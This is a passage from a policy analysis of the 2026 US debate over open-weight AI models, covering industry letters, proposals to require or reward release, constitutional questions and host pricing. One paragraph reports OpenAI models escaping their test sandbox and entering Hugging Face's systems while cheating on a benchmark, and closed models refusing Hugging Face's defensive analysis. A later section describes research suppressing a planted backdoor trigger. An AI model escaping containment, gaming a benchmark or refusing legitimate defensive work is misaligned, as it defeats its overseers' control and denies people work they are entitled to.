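Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, while Anthropic never signed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists Google and OpenAI along with Amazon, SpaceX and Lambert's publication, Interconnects. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 when Microsoft closed the list.

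In the second letter, the signatories did not ask the government to require anyone to publish a model, and the reported requests in the first were for access rather than a requirement to publish. The closest request to a mandate was for public investment in datasets, which would help people train open models but not require any company to release one. Google and OpenAI could sign because the letter left them free to keep selling closed models and opposed a power that officials might one day use against them.

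### What the signatories stand to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it profits when more organisations run their own models. Its largest customers are trying to buy less from it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, while the smaller clouds and company data centres that host open models have no such alternative. Nvidia lost $590 billion in market value in a day over an open model in 2025, but it now treats cheap models as a source of demand.

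Software companies want cheaper models, and Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told the reporter Emily Forlini that he welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese models. He also called K3 "pretty exceptional" at design. Forlini wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that she did not believe the high-minded explanations given. She thought OpenAI was mainly worried about the government dictating which models companies may sell, after officials had held back GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic's models off the market. Her reading is plausible, although Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained the company's position as a belief in access.

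Days before OpenAI signed the letter, it had sounded less friendly to open models. A spokesperson called open source part of "democratizing access" but wanted it to be part of a national framework for evaluating new models, without explaining how that would work. The company had also warned about distillation, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* recorded, but the letter defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. Altman tried to take a position between the two camps. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition of 28 July in which employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A government could use such tools to pause a model in OpenAI's data centres far more easily than one on thousands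 of private machines, so it is hard to see how Altman would get both open models and a way to slow development.

Google's position was similarly mixed. Ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. The body would test frontier models before release, voluntarily at first, and its reviews might later become binding. Google publishes the small Gemma models and sells the larger Gemini ones, so rules that applied only to frontier models would not affect its open models.

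A recent incident supported the signatories' security argument. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, but the closed models it tried refused, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 could not identify the company's work as defensive, so it turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open models and tools with defenders.

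This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests. It does not show that defenders gain more than attackers, because attackers can use GLM-5.2 just as freely. A closed developer could also solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer safeguards.

### Anthropic's position and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that openness hardly matters to that risk, since the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army uses. His lesser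 fear was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that don't behave as intended. He thought open models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but argued that banning American businesses from using them would achieve little because those businesses are not the likely attackers.

Amodei asked for three things:

- **Chips:** no sales of powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling.
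- **Distillation:** a crackdown on industrial-scale copying, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones.
- **Testing:** mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen some kinds of competition. He disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders, citing biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wanted pre-release tests to settle such questions.

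Officials' testing methods would determine how much the policy differed from a ban. If evaluators tested open models with their safeguards removed, every open model above some level of ability would fail, while an equally capable closed model might pass because its developer keeps the filters on. Amodei pointed to new training methods that might make open models safer, but acknowledged that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. In June, Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent tests, with fines tied to global revenue.

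Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that a company persuades the government to write rules that keep its competitors out. Sacks made the accusation on 14 October 2025, two weeks after California adopted SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which was narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047. He accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026. Sacks has interests of his own, since his venture capital firm invests in technology companies.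 Gizmodo reported continuing questions about his position, although he and the firm claimed to have sold large parts of their AI holdings.

Lambert, who has built open models at Ai2, wrote that Anthropic had published little technical evidence of distillation and that the proposed remedies would mostly benefit Anthropic. He argued that if its models were as dangerous as it claimed, it should be able to secure its own service, yet outsiders had got into Mythos during a restricted trial. He also wrote that Anthropic was in effect asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Amodei's statement two weeks later contradicts this, at least in its wording. But Amodei did not explain which penalties he had in mind, and sanctions for distillation could drive K3 off American clouds even if nobody called them a ban.

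Amodei responded to the wider charge by saying that a ban would protect American companies from competition "but that has never been my goal". His record gives this some support, since he opposed a ban on Chinese models, which would probably have been worth more to Anthropic than mandatory tests. He also supported exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But chip controls and action against distillation would both slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors. This evidence is not enough to separate the company's safety concerns from its commercial interest. Even if Sacks were right about the motive, that would not settle the question about biology.

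The two closed-model companies also differ over how strict the rules should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue. OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision.

### Researchers, think tanks and the limits of open weights

Academic researchers care for a different reason, which is that they need models whose inner workings they can examine. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Lambert and Stanford's Landay argue that weights alone are not enough to study a model properly.

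Their objection also weakens one of the main arguments in the letter of 24 July. The signatories compared open models to open-source software, which became more secure because many people could examine it. But nobody can read trillions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line. Researchers can run experiments on the weights, which is more than most closed services allow, but without the training data they often cannot tell where a fault came from. The signatories asked the government to invest in shared datasets but did not offer to publish their own.

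Think tanks and campaigners also disagree with one another. New America's Open Technology Institute has supported open models since the NTIA consultation. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development, and told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment". A pause would make the choice between open and closed frontier models much less important. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has its own plan for getting more models released.

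Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed a middle course, according to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*. A developer would first offer a model as a monitored service, then widen access in stages up to full publication as the evidence of safety allowed. This would address part of Amodei's worry without a government test, though the developer would be judging its own evidence.

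### Meta's return to open weights

Lambert had written in July that the best solution for open models was for an American company to release one comparable to the Chinese ones, so that the debate would no longer be about China. He named Microsoft and Meta as companies with a business reason to do it, because cheap AI makes their other products more valuable, but he had little faith in Meta's new leadership.

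In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion weights that runs on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with it, *The Future is for Everyone*, which argued that safety rests on a balance of power. He defended distillation and asked for looser rules on training data, saying the existing rules put American open models at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. He still supported export controls on chips. Looser data rules would help Meta's closed models as much as its open ones, and authors have sued the company over the books it trained on.

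On 15 October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had added safety training and that the model met the company's own thresholds for release. Meta set those thresholds and ran the process, and on the day of release it had not yet published its full evaluation report. The licence lets "many developers" use the model free of charge, so others evidently have to pay or ask permission. Meta now also sells access to its models through an API, which it did not do in 2024, when Zuckerberg wrote that selling access was not its business.

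Meta made this choice voluntarily, after the White House had left open models out of pre-release testing. No actor in the table has asked for a release condition or an openness mandate, so the columns go no further than subsidies.

| Actor | Restrict | Permit or encourage | Subsidise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre | Pause advanced AI development, open or closed | – | – |
| Democratic senators, 2025 | Limit American open-weight models to slow China | Objected to the Action Plan's support | – |
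| Anthropic | Block capable models, open or closed, that fail mandatory tests | Yes, for models without dangerous abilities | – |
| Kratsios and Bessent | Possible sanctions on Chinese firms that distil American models | Yes, for American models | Kratsios: where industry is unlikely to invest |
| Google | A testing body whose reviews might become binding | Yes | Computing, shared data and tools |
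| OpenAI | Federal evaluation of new models, details unstated | Yes | Computing, shared data and tools |
| Little Tech Association | Targeted safeguards only | Yes, including access to Chinese models | – |
| Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face | No "premature restrictions" | Yes | Computing, shared data and tools |
| David Sacks | No federal approval before release | Yes | – |

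## Proposals that would require or reward release

No company or official in the summer 2026 debate over open models asked Congress to require anyone to publish one. Two detailed proposals, from an AI start-up and a conservative think tank, would push developers toward releasing their models, but neither would force a company to give away its best one. Federal agencies, by contrast, have had to share some of their own code for a decade.

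### What agencies already have to share

In August 2016 the White House budget office issued the Federal Source Code Policy. An agency that paid for custom software had to secure the right to share the code across government. During a three-year pilot, it also had to publish at least 20 per cent of its new custom code as open source. The policy excluded off-the-shelf commercial products. An agency could withhold code if publishing it would break the law, as with export-controlled software, or would threaten national security, privacy or the agency's own operations.

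Congress put the sharing part into law with the SHARE IT Act, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Agencies must share custom code with one another and publish basic information about it, so that one agency can find code another has already paid for. They don't have to publish the code itself. Classified code and code for national security systems are exempt, and officials can exempt other code for reasons such as privacy.

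The budget office applied the same idea to AI in April 2025. Memorandum M-25-21 tells agencies to share custom-built AI code and models with each other and to release them as open source where they can. It makes exceptions for legal limits, contracts, security, privacy and agency operations. If the Department of Veterans Affairs fine-tuned an open model to sort disability claims, for example, it should share the altered weights unless they might reveal something from veterans' records. If it bought ChatGPT subscriptions instead, it would have no model to share.

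These rules therefore cover models that taxpayers paid someone to build. Private developers must publish some information, but not the models themselves. The EU and California require summaries of training data, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

### The analog-model mandate

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a real openness mandate, though for small models only. All four work at Martian, an AI start-up. They argue that politicians keep dropping AI safety rules, from SB 1047 to Biden's executive order, because the rules seem to cost too much innovation. Their answer is a rule that would help researchers and cost the developer little. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a much smaller relative of it, which they call an analog model. The law would specify:

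- **Size:** between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the frontier model's weights.
- **Training:** the same data and objectives as the large model and the same or a similar design, finished by distillation from the large model.
- **Timing:** one to three months after the frontier model's launch.
- **Supporting material:** a description of the model and, in general terms, of its training data, with the training scripts or something equivalent.
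- **Licence:** a permissive one, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, the analog would have between 14 and 140 billion weights. The smallest would run on a laptop, and the largest would be bigger than either of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The licence terms are slightly inconsistent, because Upadhyay and colleagues would let developers forbid military or surveillance uses, but the licences they name contain no such limits and the Open Source AI Definition doesn't allow them.

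The scheme would be voluntary for a year and compulsory afterwards. Developers would file reports that national AI institutes could audit, and regulators could fine companies that failed to comply or suspend their future releases. In the United States, the scheme would rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for its legal authority. This is the weakest part of the design. The Act lets the Commerce Department restrict exports, but it is hard to find in it a power to order a company to publish. Commerce might try to make publication a condition of an export licence, but a court would probably question how the two were related. Congress would almost certainly need to pass a new law.

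Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759: $70,053 for training, $12,290 for distillation, $8,603 for safety training and $1,813 for three years of hosting. They put this at about 0.1 per cent of the cost of a frontier model, or 0.2 per cent if staff costs double the total.

This cost estimate is too low for the rule they propose. They allow 5,700 processor-hours for training, but JetMoE, the earlier model of the same size whose procedure they follow, took a reported 30,000 hours on 1.25 trillion tokens. The mandate also requires the small model to be trained on the same data as the large one. Ai2 released 9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, and training on that much at JetMoE's pace would take 216,000 hours, or about $2.7 million at the same hourly price. That is still only about half of one per cent of a $500 million training run, so the cost of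 making the model is not a serious objection.

### Do findings on small models carry over?

The mandate is worth having mainly if some of what researchers learn from the small model is also true of the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues rely on two experiments with steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers add while the model runs to shift its behaviour in a chosen way.

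In one experiment, Narmeen Oozeer, who also worked on the mandate proposal, and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion weights and a planted trigger for harmful behaviour. They found a vector that almost stopped the trigger from working, then trained a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The trigger had worked nearly every time in the larger models, but with the translated vectors it worked less than 5 per cent of the time. Vectors found directly in the larger models did only about two percentage points better. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, translated vectors usually came within 5 to 10 per cent of those found directly.

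In the other experiment, Andrew Lee and colleagues used a simple mathematical map to move seven vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights into one with 8 billion. The vectors had the same effects in the larger model. Each experiment cost $80 or less in computing time.

These results are encouraging, but they come from models closer in size than the mandate would require. In every transfer, the small model was at least an eighth of the size of the large one. The mandate would cap it at a twentieth and allow it to be as small as a two-hundredth. Lee and colleagues found that models with between 1 and 70 billion weights represent words in similar ways, which suggests that transfer might work across wider gaps, but nobody in these experiments transferred a vector across a gap as wide as the mandate's, or into a frontier model.

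Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than Upadhyay and colleagues suggest. They write that GPT-4, trained on answers from the much smaller GPT-2, recovered over 90 per cent of its normal performance. The OpenAI researchers who ran that experiment described the result more modestly, saying that the resulting model typically performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

Translating a vector requires access to the large model's internals, so outsiders could find a fix using the analog but only the developer could install it. Upadhyay and colleagues also accept that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models. Those are probably the behaviours that worry safety researchers most. With an analog, the academics Lambert worried about would still have something more current to study.

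### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed making the release of open-weight models a condition of antitrust protection. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on restricting trade, and the leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from it when they cooperate on security, including against Chinese distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would require a company that claimed the protection to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A company could avoid this obligation by declining the protection, but would be bound once it accepted, as the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* makes clear.

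The release schedule is the most useful part of the idea. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary one-offs. A firm building products on a model wants to know that a better version will follow. Regular releases would also let many hosting companies offer the same American model, and competition would push its price towards the cost of computing, as already happens with Chinese models. The laboratories could still keep their newest models closed.

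A released model has to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the company's intellectual property. The proposal acknowledges that the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow. Kimi K3 has made it narrower, because an American model good enough to beat K3 at front-end coding would also compete with Fable 5. The bargain might work better in areas where the Chinese models are further behind.

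It also depends on how much the protection is worth, and lawyers disagree about that. Contributors to Just Security reported in August 2026 that employees of leading developers often blame their own lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had made this worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidance on collaboration between competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. Lawfare suggests that they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention.

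Antitrust officials mostly think an exemption is unnecessary. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The current head of the division, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. If they are right, companies can get most of what they need from a meeting and have little reason to give away models in exchange for an exemption.

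Antitrust protection would be worth much more to companies if it covered agreements to slow down development. Dario Amodei called for such agreements in September 2026, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined him the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a pacing deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing laws protecting joint research would cover it only in part. But a safe harbour wide enough to include pacing would also be the kind that antitrust officials like least. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Congress would also have to make sure that companies allowed to talk to each other didn't agree on how weak their open models should be.

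### Conditions on public money and lighter duties

A government can also make release a condition of funding. US federal grants have usually let recipients keep their patents and copyrights, while the government reserves a free licence for its own purposes. Requiring recipients to publish model weights would go further than this, and further than the Action Plan, which asked federally funded researchers to disclose only their datasets. The requirement would be easy to defend, since the public would get access to models it had paid for. But it would have little effect on the largest companies, which pay for their training runs with investors' money. Ai2 received $152 million, which was large for a public grant for open models, but it would have published its models anyway.

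Lambert prefers new investment to conditions on existing funding. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he relaunched his American DeepSeek Project as a coalition called ATOM (American Truly Open Models). ATOM relies on persuading people to fund open models and would not require anyone to release one.

Governments can also reward release more mildly, by placing lighter duties on open developers. The EU exempts most open models from some paperwork, and the White House left open models out of its testing scheme in August 2026. The Straits Times reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended keeping that scheme voluntary by arguing that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection would also apply to an openness mandate, especially one with fixed size limits.

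Exemptions reward openness with less scrutiny. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can let anyone post any model online and also prevent catastrophic misuse. An exemption large enough to persuade a frontier company to release its models would have to remove serious duties from models that might need them. A small exemption would be safer but would mostly reward developers who already release their models.

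### Vanderbilt's neutrality rule

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2026) proposes regulating how companies sell access to closed models. It borrows from net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike.

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude by default. In April 2025 it had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. After the press reported a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would end its direct access to certain Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated customers left for competing tools. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and another coding company eventually bought Windsurf. Anthropic also sells a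 coding tool that competes with Windsurf's, which gave it a second reason to end the access.

Under the rule, a provider could not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, access, speed or reliability, and its own products would count as customers. The draft statute would also forbid it to:

- bundle a model with products that the customer doesn't need in order to use it;
- favour companies it has invested in when computing power is short;
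- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer.

Providers would have to post their prices, service policies and reasons for refusing customers. They could still charge more for faster service and turn away criminals, sanctioned companies and firms under a foreign adversary's control. Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to enact the rule. The alternatives are an FTC regulation, separate antitrust cases against each company, or voluntary promises. An FTC regulation would certainly end up in court, and Ramzanali and Rajan don't trust voluntary promises.

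The phrase "similarly situated" would cause the most argument. Ramzanali and Rajan are confident that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule. Anthropic's lawyers would answer that a customer about to join its main competitor is not in the same position as other customers, and the draft does not settle the point. The draft also has no size threshold, so a start-up offering a small model would have the same duties as Google.

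A neutrality rule addresses one reason companies want open weights, the fear that a supplier will discriminate against them. It doesn't help researchers, or a hospital that wants to keep its records in-house. Nor does it protect customers when a provider withdraws a model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, because that treats all customers equally. The rule could also apply to some open models. Ramzanali and Rajan mention Llama, whose licence requires the largest users to ask for permission, and Moonshot's separate agreements with large hosting companies raise the same problem.

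### Bills and lawsuits

The main federal bills on frontier models would require developers to disclose more about their models but not to release them. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced in March 2026, would have the FTC set rules on what the largest developers must reveal about training. Beyer said he didn't want companies "giving away their secret sauce", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation feared that the disclosures would mainly help people sue AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would require safety plans, reports on models and reports of incidents. On Mowshowitz's first reading, it would also create an emergency shutdown power, but the developer of an open model could not shut down other people's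 copies.

Elon Musk came closer to asking for compelled release. He helped found and fund OpenAI, then sued it in February 2024, alleging that it had broken a promise to put the public before profit. Nobel and colleagues note that he demanded the company return to its open-source roots, then offered to drop the case if it renamed itself "ClosedAI". His company xAI published the weights of its Grok model in March 2024. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court in August, which focused on OpenAI's change into a for-profit company.

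Musk relied on an alleged promise by one organisation, so even a complete victory would have imposed no duty on Google or Anthropic. OpenAI still sells its leading models only as a service. Antitrust courts have a broader power to make a company share its assets, but only after finding that it broke the law. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, and a court could conceivably issue a similar order for model weights.

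### One model under each design

In this hypothetical example, an American company called Northlake launches N-5, a closed model with 2 trillion weights, on 1 March 2027. The antitrust bargain in this example is a law that sets a release date every six months, with the next on 1 September. The grant is $20 million that an agency gives Northlake for a model that helps scientists. The last row adds a full mandate to publish frontier models, for comparison.

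| Design | What Northlake publishes | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on agencies' own code | Nothing, since N-5 is a private product | – | – |
| Analog mandate | A model with 10 to 100 billion weights, with scripts and a description of the data | 1 April to 1 June 2027 | Northlake tests it for security; a federal institute may audit |
| Antitrust bargain, if Northlake accepts | A capable open-weight version of one of its models | 1 September 2027, if the model passes | Independent evaluators |
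| Antitrust bargain, if it declines | Nothing | – | – |
| Condition on the grant | The science model | When the grant requires | The agency that paid |
| Lighter duties for open models | Nothing, unless it chooses to | Its own decision | Nobody in government before release, under the August 2026 exemption |
| Neutrality rule | Prices and service policies, but no weights | From launch | The FTC or another agency |
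| Full openness mandate | N-5 itself | Whenever the law says | A tester with power to exempt dangerous models |

Suppose a hospital wants to stop depending on Northlake. Under the analog mandate, it could run a model with 10 billion weights on its own server, but that model could not do everything N-5 does. Under the neutrality rule, it would pay the same for N-5 as similar hospitals. It could run N-5 itself only under the full mandate, and would then need expensive machines or a hosting company.

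### Trade secrets and property

Lawyers for Northlake would start with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The weights of a closed model probably qualify, and publishing them would permanently destroy the secret.

The Supreme Court held in a 1984 case involving the chemical company Monsanto that trade secrets can be property in this sense. But Monsanto lost part of the case, because companies that submitted safety data after Congress announced it might disclose such data had accepted that possibility in exchange for registering their pesticides. A legislature could try the same approach with AI by announcing that anyone who launches a frontier model after a certain date must publish specified material.

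In 2015 the Court limited that argument. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit given in exchange. It said the Monsanto case was different because it concerned dangerous products and information about their hazards. So a mandate would probably do better in court if Congress justified it by safety, as Upadhyay and colleagues do, than by competition with China. A safety justification might still fail, since in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients in tobacco companies' products, even though tobacco is very hazardous.

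The analog mandate would expose less than a full mandate, but outsiders could still learn about N-5's design from a small model of the same family and the scripts that produced it. Upadhyay and colleagues would let companies keep their best training methods and detailed data secret, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to provide scripts that make the work reproducible. Among the measures that would lead to the release of weights, the antitrust bargain raises the fewest secrecy problems because Northlake could decline it. The neutrality rule would not require companies to disclose secrets, and it resembles duties that phone companies have had for generations.

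### Compelled speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from compelling speech as well as from suppressing it. If courts accepted the argument that publishing weights is protected speech, a law forcing Northlake to publish them would be as constitutionally suspect as a ban on publishing them. A mandate would be easier to defend if courts decided that weights are more like a machine than speech, but so would a ban. Supporters of mandatory release therefore have to give up one of the better arguments against restricting it.

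Disclosure requirements are easier to defend because courts usually accept laws that make companies reveal uncontroversial facts about what they sell, such as ingredients or prices. That would help the neutrality rule and Beyer's bill. xAI is testing the limits of this principle in a suit it filed in December 2025 to block California's law on training-data summaries, which it argues is both compelled speech and a taking of its trade secrets. In early 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law. Grant conditions are safer still if they cover only the model that the public paid for. A condition that required Northlake to publish N-5 to get funding for a science model would be much more vulnerable.

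### The incentive to invest

Suppose a company called Northlake spent $500 million training a model, N-5, that earns $80 million a month after running costs. Northlake would recover its money in a little over six months. If the law made it publish N-5 on launch day, hosting companies would soon sell access to the model for little more than the cost of computing. If that cut Northlake's earnings to $10 million a month, recovering the money would take more than four years, long after N-5 had become obsolete. Investors would probably stop funding such models unless the developer, like Meta, made its money elsewhere. A delay before publication would reduce the loss, by an amount that depends on how fast open models would catch up anyway.

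The analog mandate is much less of a threat, since a small model would compete mainly with small models that are already free. But the evidence that it would cost developers nothing is poor. Upadhyay and colleagues say Llama has led to more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies without measurably reducing Meta's sales of access to its models. However, Llama was Meta's full model, not a reduced one, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access was not Meta's business, so there was little revenue to lose.

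Upadhyay and colleagues also compare their mandate to generic drug law, which lets rivals copy a medicine once its patent expires. But a drug company gets years of exclusive sales in return for disclosure, while Northlake would get nothing for its analog and would hand its competitors a small model it had distilled for them.

Companies also can no longer correct a model once they publish it, as OpenAI told NTIA in 2024. For the analog mandate, Upadhyay and colleagues rely on the size limit, the delay and a security evaluation before release. But Northlake would do that evaluation itself, and a company that didn't want to publish would have a reason to find a problem.

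### Complying with weak models

Northlake's cheapest way to satisfy the analog mandate would be to publish a model with 10 billion weights on the last permitted day. The rule has a size limit but no minimum quality, so a model distilled with little effort would also comply, and an auditor would find it hard to prove that Northlake could have done better.

The antitrust bargain requires "capable" models. Evaluators can measure capability, but the word gives companies wide latitude. OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes. That is a sensible approach to safety, but a company that wanted to look open while protecting its sales would do the same. Congress could require each release to match the best open-weight model already available, including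 Chinese models. Companies would then have to publish stronger models as their competitors improved, and after a release like K3 they would have to publish something close to their best. Many would probably give up the antitrust protection instead.

The analog mandate applies when a laboratory releases a frontier model, so companies could also avoid it by keeping the model internal. Northlake, for example, could use N-5 only for its own research, sell a smaller model that fell below the threshold and publish nothing.

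## What usage data and outages show about competition and resilience

Supporters of an openness mandate expect it to make AI cheaper and let users keep working when a provider fails. Developers, most of them Chinese, have already voluntarily released enough strong open models to partly test both claims. The evidence on prices is fairly good. Figures on who uses which models are plentiful but hard to compare, and the evidence on provider failures comes from a handful of incidents.

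### How published weights lower prices

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable servers can sell access to it. Customers can then switch to a cheaper host without changing models, so prices should fall towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute thinks this is why Chinese models win largely on price.

Closed models also face competition, but from other models. A firm that switches from Claude to Gemini has to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests, whereas a firm that moves an open model to another host keeps the same model. Gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many models and hosts, have made both switches easier. OpenRouter lets a developer change models by editing one name in the request.

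For example, 24 companies sold access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in late November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Z.ai had released the model, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 18 August. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and compares their prices, combines each host's charges into one blended price. It assumes that 70 per cent of tokens are input the host has recently processed and stored, 20 per cent are new input and 10 per cent are output. Z.ai charges $0.26, $1.40 and $4.40 per million tokens respectively, so its blended price is $0.18 + $0.28 + $0.44 = $0.90.

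| Host | Blended price per million tokens | Compared with Z.ai's price |
|---|---|---|
| Multiverse Computing | $0.12 | 13% |
| Wafer | $0.35 | 39% |
| Supernova (4-bit version) | $0.41 | 46% |
| Z.ai, the developer | $0.90 | 100% |
| Scaleway | $2.52 | 280% |

Competition has clearly pushed some prices below the developer's own. Prices still vary 21-fold, which the simple argument doesn't predict for identical products, but the products differ somewhat. Some hosts store each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 or more, which saves memory and can make answers slightly worse. Others charge for speed. The fastest host finished an average test task in 5.6 minutes and the slowest in 26.7. Location also affects price. The French developer Mistral hosts GLM-5.3 in Europe for 10 per cent more than Z.ai charges.

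*Z.ai*, OpenRouter's page on the model, shows which listings customers used. Eight of the 49 standard listings, probably including Z.ai's own, charged exactly Z.ai's price. Yet about 78 per cent of the tokens went to listings that charged less than Z.ai for output, and 31 per cent went to the single listing with the lowest prices. This is strong evidence that customers switch, although OpenRouter's software does much of the switching for them. A company that buys from one cloud provider under an annual contract probably shops around less.

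Prices also fell over time. When GLM-5.2 was new, in June 2026, most hosts charged the same as Z.ai, $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, according to AI Stats' price listings. By late November one of them, DeepInfra, charged $0.56 and $1.80, about 60 per cent less, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. GLM-5.2 was out of date by then, but age alone doesn't explain the cut, because DeepInfra charged the same $0.56 for input to the newer GLM-5.3. Some of the cut may be because DeepInfra's GLM-5.2 was a 4-bit version in November.

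How close these prices are to the cost of computing depends on how busy the servers are. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that owning and running an Nvidia B200 chip cost a large cloud company $1.73 an hour in July 2026, or $13.84 for a server with eight. A host that earned money only from output would have to sell 3.1 million tokens an hour to cover that at $4.40 per million, or 9.9 million at $1.40, the lowest output price on OpenRouter. Hosts also earn from input, but the pattern is the same. Only a host with steady demand can cover its costs at the lowest prices, which may be why one listing took nearly a third of the tokens. It could also be selling at a loss to win customers.

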